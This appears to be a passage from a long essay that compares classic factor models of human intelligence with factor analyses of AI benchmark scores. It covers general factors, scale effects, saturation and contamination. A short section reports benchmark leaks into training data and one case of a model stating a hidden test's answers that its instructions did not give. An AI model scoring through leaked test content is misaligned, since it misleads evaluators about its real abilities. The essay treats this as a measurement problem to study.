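*Modeling the construct validity of the Berlin Intelligence Structure Model* (Süß and Beauducel, 2015) describes how Jäger developed the model. He collected about 2,000 tasks from the research literature so that his results would depend less on one theorist's favourite tests. He then cut them to about 200 and gave those to college students. An ordinary factor analysis produced the four operations but no contents. Jäger suspected that the operations were masking the contents, particularly because students are all well practised with words and simple arithmetic and so would differ little in these skills.

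He therefore added up tasks in a way that cancelled the differences between operations. Suppose each task's score is the sum of a general part, an operation part, a content part and a leftover. Average four verbal tasks, one for each operation, and the result is

general + (reasoning + memory + creativity + speed)/4 + verbal + a smaller leftover

The verbal, numerical and figural averages all contain the same operation part, so that part can't make two verbal averages correlate more strongly with each other than with the numerical ones. Only the content can do that, and the three expected content factors appeared.

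Guilford's cells could, in principle, produce the same result. If verbal reasoning, verbal memory, verbal creativity and verbal speed were four unrelated abilities, two verbal averages would still share all four and look like measures of one verbal ability. So it is safer to look at the cells before averaging across operations.

Süß and Beauducel provide those figures for 910 German-speaking pupils aged 14 to 19, who took 45 tasks. They combined the tasks within each cell, then compared the 66 correlations between cells.

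| What two cells share | Number of pairs | Median correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operation | 12 | 0.46 | 0.32 to 0.63 |
| The content | 18 | 0.34 | 0.14 to 0.62 |
| Neither | 36 | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.40 |

Sharing an operation adds about 0.21 to the correlation and sharing a content adds about 0.09, so both axes matter, but operations matter more. The 0.25 in the last row is what one would expect from a general factor.

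The individual correlations are less regular. Figural speed and figural reasoning correlate only 0.14, less than the typical pair that shares neither operation nor content. Verbal reasoning and numerical speed share neither but correlate 0.40. Süß and Beauducel suggest that the numerical speed tasks, one of which involves spotting numbers divisible by seven, required reasoning from pupils who had not practised basic arithmetic enough. Guilford had met the same difficulty when he moved simple arithmetic from convergent production to memory.

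A model with one general factor, four operation factors and three content factors, all uncorrelated, had a chi-square of 197 with 30 degrees of freedom. The chi-square test clearly rejects this model, although with 910 people it can detect even small errors. Figural reasoning had no significant loading on the figural factor, and numerical memory had none on the numerical factor. Süß and Beauducel concluded that the data only partly supported the model, which is a fair verdict and a more candid one than the Aptitudes Research Project usually gave on its own theory.

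### What has held up in new samples

Fitting a better model to Guilford's correlations can show that he misread them, but the correlations still reflect anything peculiar about the cadets and tests he used. Findings that also appear among other people, on tests from other laboratories, deserve more confidence.

The Berlin model has some of this support. Süß and Beauducel cite replications with Brazilian pupils and Chilean students, and another with a German version of a test kit compiled in the United States. The last reanalysed existing data, but the tasks were not Jäger's. Jäger co-authored several of the replications, so they are less independent than one would like.

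Among the operations, memory and divergent production have survived best. Both have counterparts in the Berlin model and in Carroll's hierarchy, and divergent production also separated from the other operations in Lohman's reanalysis. The distinction between cognition and convergent production has not survived. Jäger's single reasoning factor covers completing analogies, judging syllogisms and solving arithmetic problems, which Guilford would have divided among cognition, convergent production and evaluation.

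Evaluation is harder to judge. Mace, Michael and Hocevar (1985) could separate it from cognition when they refit tests with semantic content in *Validity of Higher-Order Ability Constructs in Structure-of-Intellect Tests*, and Lohman noticed some tendency for evaluation tests to cluster. But the Berlin model has no separate place for evaluation, though it does have one for perceptual speed, which is not an operation in the cube.

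The contents have also done fairly well. Butler mentions two reanalyses that support them. Roid's, from 1984, found figural, symbolic and semantic factors in 26 of Guilford's tests. In the other, from 1986, semantic and symbolic content became easier to separate once the tests covered a better balance of products. Jäger's figural, numerical and verbal contents are roughly the same three, though numbers are only part of what Guilford meant by symbolic. The effect of content is modest in the 910 pupils, and it did not appear in Jäger's first analysis. The Berlin model leaves out behavioral content, and Lohman found some evidence that behavioral abilities were distinct, but much less than for the other contents.

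The products have the weakest record. The best evidence for them is the 1985 study of semantic tests, which refitted Guilford's data and, by Butler's account, could distinguish all six hypothesised product factors. That is a low standard, because with enough people, two abilities that correlate 0.90 can be statistically distinct and still rank almost everyone in the same order. The evidence against the products is that the divergent-production tests did not group by product, and that Jäger managed successfully without the axis.

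Lohman doubted that relations and transformations were products, and thought they might be types of cognition. In his reanalysis, transformations and relations had the highest loadings on the general factor, followed by systems, classes, implications and units. This order roughly follows difficulty. Seeing how a figure will look after a rotation takes more steps than recognising it, so the product axis may partly reflect how much thinking a task requires.

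A few of the cube's cells match well-established abilities, such as vocabulary, but these were known before the cube. Testing the other cells directly would require several tasks in every cell of a complete grid. The scores of the 910 German-speaking pupils would be suitable, because they took between three and five tasks for each of the Berlin model's 12 cells. A researcher could fit the broad factors to the 45 separate tasks and check whether tasks from the same cell still correlate more than those factors predict. Süß and Beauducel combined the tasks within each cell before testing the whole model. With only one score per cell, an ability specific to that cell can't be distinguished from other variation that the broad factors don't explain.

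## What factor analyses of AI benchmark scores have found

Guilford drew up a list of abilities and then looked for them in test scores, whereas most researchers who factor AI benchmark scores start with existing scores and have no particular list of abilities to defend. They still find anywhere from one factor to eight, and much of the disagreement comes from how they count factors.

### Early results: three factors, then one

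Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 AI systems on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public set of benchmark results. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose three factors using the Hull method, which balances a factor model's fit against the number of values it estimates. They then applied an oblique rotation, which lets factors correlate, and named the factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. Together, the factors accounted for 82% of the variance. Comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated only 0.22.

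To help name the factors, Burnell labelled each task with the main ability it seemed to need. The rotation didn't use these labels, so they could turn out to be wrong, and some did. Burnell labelled TruthfulQA, which tests whether a system repeats common misconceptions, as domain knowledge, but it loaded on reasoning. CivilComments, which tests whether a system can recognise toxic comments, had the label comprehension but loaded 0.83 on reasoning.

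The fit was poor, with an RMSEA (a measure of misfit per degree of freedom) of 0.26, when the usual limit is 0.08 or 0.10. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few systems, and a Bayesian analysis gave them much the same three factors. But that analysis used the same 29 systems, and a few unusual systems can create a factor almost by themselves. On reasoning, two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11, and no other system scored above 1.04. Squaring all the published scores shows that these two systems account for 78% of the variance in reasoning, and that a small version of InstructGPT, which scored −4.00 on language modelling, accounts for 56% of the variance in that factor. The study is therefore better evidence that a few early systems were unusual than that AI systems in general have three abilities.

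In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied many more systems and also tested a theory. They downloaded results for 3,862 systems from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They assigned twelve tests to four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain-specific knowledge) and put a general factor above them. This confirmatory model failed because it gave two of the four abilities a negative leftover variance, which is impossible.

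The correlations suggest that one reason was HellaSwag, a test in which a system picks the most plausible continuation of a scene. It was classed as a test of fluid reasoning, but it correlated only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two tests in that group, both mathematical, and 0.95 with Winogrande, which was classed as a reading test.

Ilić and Gignac then explored the data. A single factor fitted badly, and two factors correlated 0.78 with each other. They settled on a general factor for all twelve tests, a narrower factor for the knowledge and reading tests, and extra correlations between three pairs of similar tests. This model fitted acceptably, with an RMSEA of 0.089. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and the average loading on it was 0.81, against 0.50 on the narrower factor. But they had designed the model after looking at the same scores, much as Butler placed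 tests using Guilford's results, so its fit is less informative than the failure of their first model.

The twelve tests correlated 0.73 on average, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 that Ilić and Gignac give as typical for people. Part of the gap is due to the benchmarks' higher reliability. Their median reliability was 0.97, and Ilić and Gignac estimate about 0.75 to 0.80 for human intelligence tests in practice. Correcting both averages for attenuation gives about 0.75 for the AI systems and 0.61 for people, so a substantial difference remains.

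### What a percentage of variance refers to

In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) tested 83 systems on eight Danish tasks, including citizenship questions, news summaries and the sentiment of tweets. They report that one principal component explained 75% of the variance, but also that a first factor explained 93%.

Both figures can be right. A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights that give it as much variance as possible. Unlike a factor, it also absorbs some of the variance that belongs to one benchmark alone. Suppose eight benchmarks all correlate 0.714 with one another. The first component then accounts for

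(1 + 7 × 0.714) / 8 = 75%

of the total variance. A single factor accounts for 71% of the total variance, but for 100% of the *common* variance, because it explains every correlation. The 93% in the Danish study is probably a share of the common variance, since it and the second factor's 7% add up to 100%.

Components are especially useful for prediction. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes how Ruan and colleagues used them in 2024 for what they called observational scaling laws. They reduced 77 systems' scores on seven benchmarks to three components, which explained 96.7% of the variance. The first alone explained about 80%. They then used weaker systems' scores on the components to predict how stronger systems would do on other tasks. They kept three components because three predicted best. The predictions don't depend on whether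 the components are real abilities or on how they are rotated.

### One factor from 156 systems

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports the clearest recent evidence for a single factor. The study took the scores of 156 systems on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, and applied principal axis factoring, which leaves out the variance specific to each benchmark. One factor explained 75% of the total variance.

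All ten benchmarks had high loadings, from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, loaded 0.870, and τ-Bench, which tests how well a system deals with a user while operating software, loaded 0.818. The factor model therefore implies a correlation of 0.870 × 0.818 = 0.71 between these two benchmarks, though their tasks look very different.

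A single factor can't be rotated, so the main objection to Guilford's factors doesn't apply here. The result depends instead on the decision to keep only one factor. Haznitrama and colleagues made that decision with parallel analysis, Horn's 1965 method of comparing components from the real data with components from random numbers. Starting with the largest, the method keeps each real component that has more variance than the random component of the same rank, and stops at the first that doesn't.

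Random components are larger when there are few systems. With n systems and p benchmarks, the largest has a variance of at most about

(1 + √(p/n))²

The threshold a factor must pass is 3.9 for 29 systems and 27 tasks, 1.6 for 156 systems and ten benchmarks, and 1.1 for 2,859 systems and six benchmarks, so a small factor that fails in a small sample can pass in a large one. Holm and colleagues applied parallel analysis to the leaderboard with 2,859 systems and found two factors, although by their figures the second explained only 3% of the variance. They also found two factors in HELM Lite, a smaller version of HELM, and in a Scandinavian leaderboard.

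Parallel analysis can also miss a factor when the first one is very large. In the study of 156 systems, the ten benchmarks have ten units of variance in total, and the first component accounts for at least 7.5, leaving at most 2.5 for the other nine components. The second component of a random table this size has a variance of about 1.3, so a second ability would have to account for more than half of the remaining variance to be detected. The test is less strict if the analyst compares factors instead of components. Ilić and Gignac had this problem, since parallel analysis gave them one factor but a one-factor model did not fit.

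So the 2026 result shows that these ten benchmarks share one very large factor. It doesn't show that they share nothing else, let alone that AI systems have only one ability.

Haznitrama and colleagues looked for abilities that ordinary benchmarks miss by adapting three tests from neuropsychology and giving them to ten systems. One was Raven's matrices, which involves working out the missing piece of a pattern. The average score on the three tests correlated 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, but the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated only 0.09 with that average. The picture version correlated 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. These results suggest a separate visual ability, but only six systems had scores on both the picture version and ARC-AGI 2, so the true correlation between them could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99.

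### Four, five and eight factors

The largest number of factors comes from Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, who tested 60 systems on 44 tasks and extracted eight uncorrelated factors. They interpreted these as skills:

- general language understanding
- entailment (whether one statement follows from another) and bias
- comprehension of long documents
- following instructions and generating text
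- answering questions in specialised domains
- social and ethical judgement
- precision and fidelity
- graduate-level reasoning

They chose eight factors using Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component with a variance above 1, and a target of explaining 85% of the variance. With so few systems, Kaiser's rule does little to exclude noise. In a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, about 18 components would pass. Fewer would pass by chance in real benchmark data, where a large first component leaves less variance for the others, so the eight factors are not necessarily all noise. But some are clearly weak. No task loaded above 0.38 on the social and ethical judgement factor, so that factor explains at most 14% of any task's variance.

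Maimon and colleagues tested the solution's stability by removing systems and tasks. When they removed 30% of the systems at random, the factors moved by less than 14 degrees, and when they removed any one task, by at most 2.4 degrees. These angles are small, but they compare the spaces that two sets of factors span, and rotating the factors doesn't change the space they span. In the example of two verbal and two spatial tests, a general factor with a contrast is 0 degrees away from separate verbal and spatial abilities. They also compared the loadings directly, but only after a target rotation towards the original solution. The checks therefore support an eight-dimensional summary of the scores much better than these particular eight skills.

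They also report that the tasks on each factor gave consistent results, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.836. Alpha is a measure of reliability that rises with the number of tasks and with their average correlation. But suppose we picked four tasks with no special skill in common, whose correlations were all 0.56, the average in Burnell and colleagues' data. Their alpha would be

4 × 0.56 / (1 + 3 × 0.56) = 0.84

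A general factor could therefore produce the same consistency.

Maimon and colleagues also compared their skill scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. Across 13 systems, the average of the eight skill scores correlated 0.73 with the ratings, while a plain average of the task scores correlated about 0.86. They argue, perhaps correctly, that the plain average correlated more strongly because a few of the tasks are close to what Arena users reward. The skill scores might still be useful for seeing where two systems with similar ratings differ.

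Kearns analysed 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, using scores from Hugging Face's leaderboard. Kearns's fit statistics imply a sample of about 4,400 systems. Parallel analysis gave five factors. The largest accounted for 72% of the common variance, and 15 of the tasks loaded most heavily on it. The second accounted for 16%, and the other four tasks loaded most heavily on it, including one about tracking objects as people swap them. The remaining three factors accounted for 12%.

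The 72% may not indicate another strong general factor, because the way the common variance divides among several factors depends on the rotation. In the verbal and spatial example, the common variance divides equally between the two mixed abilities, but 83 to 17 between the general factor and the contrast. The division also depends on the scale of the scores. When Kearns adjusted the scores for guessing and for the way they level off near 100%, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the same systems and tasks now produced two factors of similar size instead of one dominant factor.

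*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) deals with rotation more openly. Its statistical model has four correlated skills, and the researchers tied each one to a benchmark they considered a good example of it: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense and BIG-Bench Hard for difficult reasoning. If each of these benchmarks can load only on its own skill, 4 × 3 = 12 loadings are set to zero, which is exactly the number of restrictions needed to fix the axes of four correlated factors.

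Defining each skill by a benchmark gives it a clear meaning, but doesn't test the choice of benchmarks, because it leaves no restrictions for the data to contradict. The other benchmarks' loadings are more informative. ARC and Winogrande, two more tests of common sense, aligned mostly with the HellaSwag skill, although they weren't used to define it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, starts from the large general factor. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI systems on a single scale using Epoch AI's scores from 41 benchmarks. A plain average would not work because no system has taken all the benchmarks, and old ones become too easy for new systems.

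According to Epoch AI, the index gives every system a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped logistic curve then connects them. Such a curve has the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the system's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a its slope. For instance, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a system at 130 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50% and one at 160 should score 73%. A steep benchmark separates systems well, but only over a narrow range of capability.

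Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together. Suppose systems A and B were tested on an old benchmark, and B and C on a harder new one. B's two scores show how the benchmarks compare, which puts A and C on the same scale even though they share no benchmark. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It requires at least four benchmark scores for each system. A system's value can shift slightly when new data are added for others.

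This is close to a one-factor model, but with a curve instead of a straight line and the slope serving as a loading. Because the index assumes one dimension, it can't reveal a second, but Epoch AI has looked for others in other ways.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, a difference of 0.11. Among the pupils who took the Berlin tests, sharing a content added 0.09 to the correlation between cells and sharing an operation added 0.21, but cells that shared neither correlated only 0.25. In absolute terms, narrower abilities may matter about as much for AI systems as for those pupils, but the benchmarks have far more in common overall than the pupils' tests do.

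Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of scores on benchmarks created since 2023, for systems with at least eight scores each. The first component had positive weights on all its main benchmarks and captured about half the variance. In a parallel analysis, the second component was on the borderline of significance and the rest were no larger than noise. The analyst estimated each missing score from the five most similar systems, which may make the systems look more regular than they are.

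The second component had positive weights on tasks where a system acts as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognised it as "Claude", the name of Anthropic's AI systems. The five highest-scoring systems were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Researchers who found such a factor in people would look for its cause in the mind or in schooling, but this one seems to reflect what the two companies chose to work on.

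Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the first component. Systems might have a single underlying ability that improves their performance on everything, or developers might work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Both explanations predict much the same correlations, as Spearman's g and Thomson's sampling model do. Epoch AI considers the second component slight evidence for unrelated abilities, which seems about right because the result is borderline.

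A later method, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each system's capability from the benchmarks in one field, without using components. A system might have an index of 160 for mathematics and 155 overall. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude were better at software and worse at mathematics than their general index would predict. For two recent versions, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the gap in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point. The overall pattern supports the second component's contrast between practical work and mathematics, but a difference that a company can remove within a few releases is not much like a fixed human ability.

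### How the methods compare with Guilford's

The table gives the main analyses in order of year. The percentages refer to total variance unless the table says otherwise.

| Study | AI systems × benchmarks | Extraction and rotation | Factors or components | What set the number | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 × 27 | Maximum likelihood, oblique | 3 | Hull method | 82% together |
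| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 × 12 | Confirmatory, no rotation | 1 general, 1 narrower | Revision after a planned model failed | 65.6% for the general factor |
| Holm and colleagues (2024) | 83 × 8 | Principal components and exploratory factors | 1 | Parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule | 75% for the first component |
| Ruan and colleagues (2024) | 77 × 7 | Principal components, no rotation | 3 | Accuracy of predictions | 96.7% together, about 80% for the first |
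| Maimon and colleagues (2025) | 60 × 44 | Principal axis, uncorrelated factors | 8 | Kaiser's rule and a target of 85% | At least 85%, by the target |
| Epoch AI, component analysis | Systems with at least 8 scores | Principal components, no rotation | 1, and 1 borderline | Parallel analysis | About 50% for the first |
| Kearns (2026) | About 4,400 × 19 | Exploratory factors | 5 | Parallel analysis | 72% of common variance for the first |
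| Haznitrama and colleagues (2026) | 156 × 10 | Principal axis, nothing to rotate | 1 | Parallel analysis | 75% |

Most of these researchers used the scores to decide how many factors to keep, though their rules differed. Ilić and Gignac instead specified four abilities and a general factor in advance, and reported that this model did not fit the data. The Epoch Capabilities Index also has a structure fixed in advance, with one dimension. Guilford's group fixed the number of factors and a target pattern of loadings, then revised the target until the results matched it reasonably well.

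None of the AI studies rotated the factors towards a theory's predictions, so Horn and Knapp's objection that random theories fit about as well under such rotation doesn't apply to them. But some have less data per variable than Guilford had. The 1966 study of classes had about four students per variable, while Maimon and colleagues had 1.4 systems per task, Burnell and colleagues had 1.1, and Haznitrama and colleagues had almost 16.

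Maimon and colleagues also kept their factors uncorrelated, as Guilford did for most of the project. This spreads any general factor over all eight skills, so a system that is good at everything gets high scores on several supposedly independent skills.

The factor names are a weak point in most of the studies, because the researchers chose them after seeing the loadings. In Guilford's cube, the names came from definitions that existed before the data. Maimon and colleagues had two AI systems, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, suggest names from summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. This reduces the influence of one person's preferences, but it can't make a mixed factor coherent. The factor for graduate-level reasoning includes TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, with a loading of 0.42. The factor for precision combines mathematics with summarising stories. Maimon and colleagues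 explain that both require exactness. This is plausible, but many of the explanations that Dunham and colleagues gave for tests that loaded on the wrong factor were also plausible.

### Why none of the factors is a cell

These factors cut across all three axes of the cube, and none corresponds to a single cell. Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor, for example, includes arithmetic word problems, patterns of abstract symbols and recognizing toxic comments. In Guilford's terms, these tasks differ in content (semantic, symbolic and perhaps behavioral) and probably in operation. The same study's comprehension factor covers answering questions about a passage and summarizing one. The general factor in the study of 156 systems covers tasks ranging from science questions to computer work.

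Some of the narrower factors slightly resemble a whole category in Guilford's model. Ilić and Gignac's factor for knowledge and reading partly resembles semantic content, and Maimon and colleagues' social judgement factor partly resembles behavioral content. But neither gives much support to Guilford's axes, because the semantic category would also include the word problems that Ilić and Gignac counted as reasoning, and the social factor is one of the weakest of the eight.

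These results don't refute the cells either, because nobody built the batteries to look for them. Testing all 120 cells in the cube would take at least 240 tests, two per cell. The largest battery here has 44 tasks, enough for at most 22 cells even if every task fitted a cell perfectly, and the ten benchmarks in the 2026 study could cover at most five. Separating the cells from the broader categories would also require complete groups of crossed cells, which even Butler's batteries lacked.

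Most benchmarks don't fit in one cell of Guilford's cube. Terminal-Bench, one of the ten, tests whether a system can carry out realistic tasks by typing commands. The system has to understand the instructions, produce commands and check the results, which involves at least three operations, but the benchmark reports only one score. MMLU combines many school and professional subjects, and Burnell had to label it "mixed".

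The ten benchmarks leave out large parts of the cube. None rewards a system for giving many different good answers, so they don't test divergent production, which is the best candidate in Guilford's data for an ability distinct from the general factor.

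## Why the number of AI factors depends on the sample

The *ADELE technical blog* says that factor counts conflict mainly because the population of AI systems keeps changing and because each study uses only a moderate set of benchmarks. Guilford's batteries had the second problem too. The first is less intuitive, because it seems odd that the number of abilities should change when the same benchmarks are given to different systems.

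### The same skills in two samples

Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of scale and a skill that only that benchmark requires. Scale here stands for whatever makes larger and newer systems better at nearly everything, such as more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more data and more computing power. Each skill has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to scale and to the other skills. If scale has a variance of V among the systems tested, any two scores correlate

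V / (V + 1)

On a leaderboard with systems of all sizes, V might be 9, which gives a correlation of 0.90. Among frontier systems of similar size, V might be 0.25, which gives 0.20. The skills vary equally and are equally independent in both samples. The same arithmetic applies to Guilford's officer candidates, whose similarity also lowered the correlations.

The number of factors can also change. Suppose there are three coding benchmarks and three visual ones, and each score is the sum of scale, skill in the field, and a remainder specific to that benchmark. The field skills and the remainders each have a variance of 1.

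| | Systems of all sizes (V = 9) | Similar frontier systems (V = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within a field | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Correlation between fields | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Variance of the largest component (out of 6) | 5.27 | 2.44 |
| Variance of the second component | 0.36 | 1.78 |

Kaiser's rule, which keeps components with a variance above 1, gives one factor in the first sample and two in the second. With 100 systems in each sample, parallel analysis gives the same counts, because the largest component of a random table that size has a variance of only about 1.55.

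Both results are correct. Scale accounts for most of the differences among systems of all sizes, while similar systems differ mostly in whether they are better at coding or at vision. The first sample therefore doesn't show that coding and vision are one ability.

### How much of the general factor is scale

Real leaderboards mix very different systems. Epoch AI warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that correlations will be higher when benchmarks have sparse data over a wide range of dates, since systems released years apart differ on almost any task. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) used 39 systems released between 2019 and 2025 and found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. This is unsurprising, because the sample spans six years of progress.

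To measure the effect of size, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve for each of the 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks that predicts a system's score from its number of parameters, then correlated the parts of the scores that the curves did not explain. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the variance of the largest component fell from 11.70 to 9.34, out of 19. So size accounts for some of the general factor, but a large one remains. Parameter count is a crude measure of scale, though, because two systems of the same size can have very different training data.

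*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release dates instead of parameter counts because developers of frontier systems mostly don't publish the counts. The data came from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in July 2026. Zhu treated each setting of a system, such as low or high reasoning effort, as a separate configuration, and 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. In a three-factor solution, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half the variation in its scores (R² = 0.505). After Zhu removed the straight-line trend with date from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%, and parallel analysis still gave one factor.

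Zhu doesn't regard the date trend as noise, which seems right, because newer systems are better and that matters when comparing systems from different years. But a factor that mostly separates old systems from new ones is little help in choosing among this month's best systems.

There is also evidence that scale affects some abilities more than others. Maimon and colleagues report that parameter count made much difference to only one of their eight factors, and that training data and targeted practice mattered more for the rest. They had few systems with 70 billion parameters or more, so they may have underestimated the effect of size. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* reports that its four skills improve with scale at different rates. Unequal effects would still produce a general factor, as long as more scale helps with every benchmark.

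### Relatives on the leaderboard

Many AI systems are copies of others with small changes, so they are not independent cases. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists a family of 143 systems that all derive from Qwen 2.5-7B. Developers made them by training that model further or by merging, which averages the parameters of several systems. The leaderboard Kearns used had 4,576 systems but only 64 architectures, or basic designs.

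We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose there are n = 600 systems in families of m = 30, and that members of the same family correlate ρ = 0.8 on any one benchmark. If two benchmarks have nothing to do with each other, their correlation will vary by chance about as much as it would with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ²) = 600 / (1 + 29 × 0.64) = 31

independent systems. A parallel analysis of twelve benchmarks that assumed 600 independent rows would keep a first component with a variance above about 1.3. With 31 rows the threshold would be about 2.6. A peculiarity of two or three large families could easily fall between these values and look like an ability. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates for this reason, but two systems can share an ancestor without being near-duplicates.

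Even a small change to the sample can alter the results. When Zhu used one row for each of the 89 underlying systems instead of one for each of the 96 configurations, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

The position of the axes may explain part of this jump. Zhu's three factors have variances of 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, in units of one benchmark, but the second principal component of the same data has a variance of 0.91. If the three-factor solution fits well, rotating its axes to make the first factor as large as possible would therefore raise that factor's share to at least 83%.

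### Too few systems to count factors

Before looking at the scores, Zhu predicted that adjusting for date would reduce the first factor's share by at least 15 points. The drop was 14.9 points, and Zhu reported the prediction as failed. Missing by 0.1 points means little, because the estimate is so uncertain. When Zhu repeatedly drew new samples from the 96 configurations, the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data hardly show whether adjusting for date reduces the share at all.

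The number of factors also depended on the counting rule. Parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule gave one factor, while the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a statistical model for each number it estimates, gave four. With 96 rows and twelve benchmarks, the second component would have needed a variance of about 1.57 to pass parallel analysis. A real ability that affected only one or two benchmarks would probably not have reached that threshold.

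Zhu therefore tested four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as GDPval, in a different way. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The reduction in squared error was small (0.037), but its 95% interval (0.019 to 0.055) excluded zero. Three factors also predicted most of the other eight benchmarks better than the average did.

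This is good evidence that the scores contain more than one dimension, even though parallel analysis found only one factor. But the advantage depended on methods that add up weighted scores. Prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the four benchmarks less well overall, did better with the plain average.

### Benchmarks that are too easy

A benchmark can also lose its value for factor analysis as systems improve. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top systems score near the highest level observed and their differences are too small to distinguish from chance. They measured this with an index between 0 and 1:

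index = e^(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the chance error expected in the difference between them. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had a high index (at least 0.7), including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

These counts depend on an arbitrary choice. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error as if a benchmark with n questions had only √n. If the best system scores 95% on 900 questions and the fifth-best scores 93%, the index is 0.90, but it would be 0.04 if the calculation used all 900 questions. When they recalculated the index with the full number of questions, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. Their ranking is therefore more dependable than the claim that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated.

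As a benchmark saturates, the real differences between systems may shrink while the chance error stays about the same. If so, the benchmark becomes less reliable and its correlations with other benchmarks fall, as they did for Guilford's short tests. It can then seem to measure something separate from the general factor when it is mostly measuring noise.

Saturation can also create a factor. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of weak, medium and strong systems, which differ in only one ability. On two easy benchmarks, the weak systems score 20% and the others score 90%. On two hard ones, the strong systems score 80% and the others score 10%. The easy benchmarks correlate 1.00 with each other, as do the hard ones, but each easy benchmark correlates only 0.50 with each hard one. A factor analyst needs two factors to explain these correlations and might call them "basic skills" and "advanced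 reasoning", although one ability determines every score.

High saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 55% of those over five years old and 43% of those less than two years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Larger test sets were associated with less saturation. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

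### Training on the test

AI systems can also score well because their training data contained the test questions or something close to them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the data used in the later stages of training Olmo 3, an AI system with public training data, for items that mean the same as a test question but are worded differently. Ordinary filters miss these duplicates. They found them for 76% of the CodeForces test set and all of MBPP, both programming benchmarks.

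They then trained systems on duplicates of some of the questions in a benchmark and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points, or by 10 to 11 points when the proportion of duplicates was realistic. The gains mostly didn't carry over to similar benchmarks.

Contamination can weaken the general factor as well as inflate it, which is the more common worry. In the earlier example, the frontier systems' scores correlate 0.20. Adding a contamination effect with a variance of 1 to each score lowers the correlation to 0.25 / 2.25 = 0.11 if exposure to one benchmark is independent of exposure to the other, and raises it to 1.25 / 2.25 = 0.56 if the same systems have seen both. Spiesberger and colleagues' results suggest that training mostly affects one benchmark at a time, so contamination strengthens a shared factor only when developers whose training data include one benchmark's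 questions tend to include the others' as well.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) suggests that benchmark leaks may be becoming more common. It reports that test sets have entered the training data of base systems, from which developers build many others. All the systems built from one base could then share the same advantage on several benchmarks. In another case, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated all four vocal ranges that a hidden test for a music task would check, though the instructions didn't include them. This one example doesn't show how common the problem is.

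### The structured capabilities model

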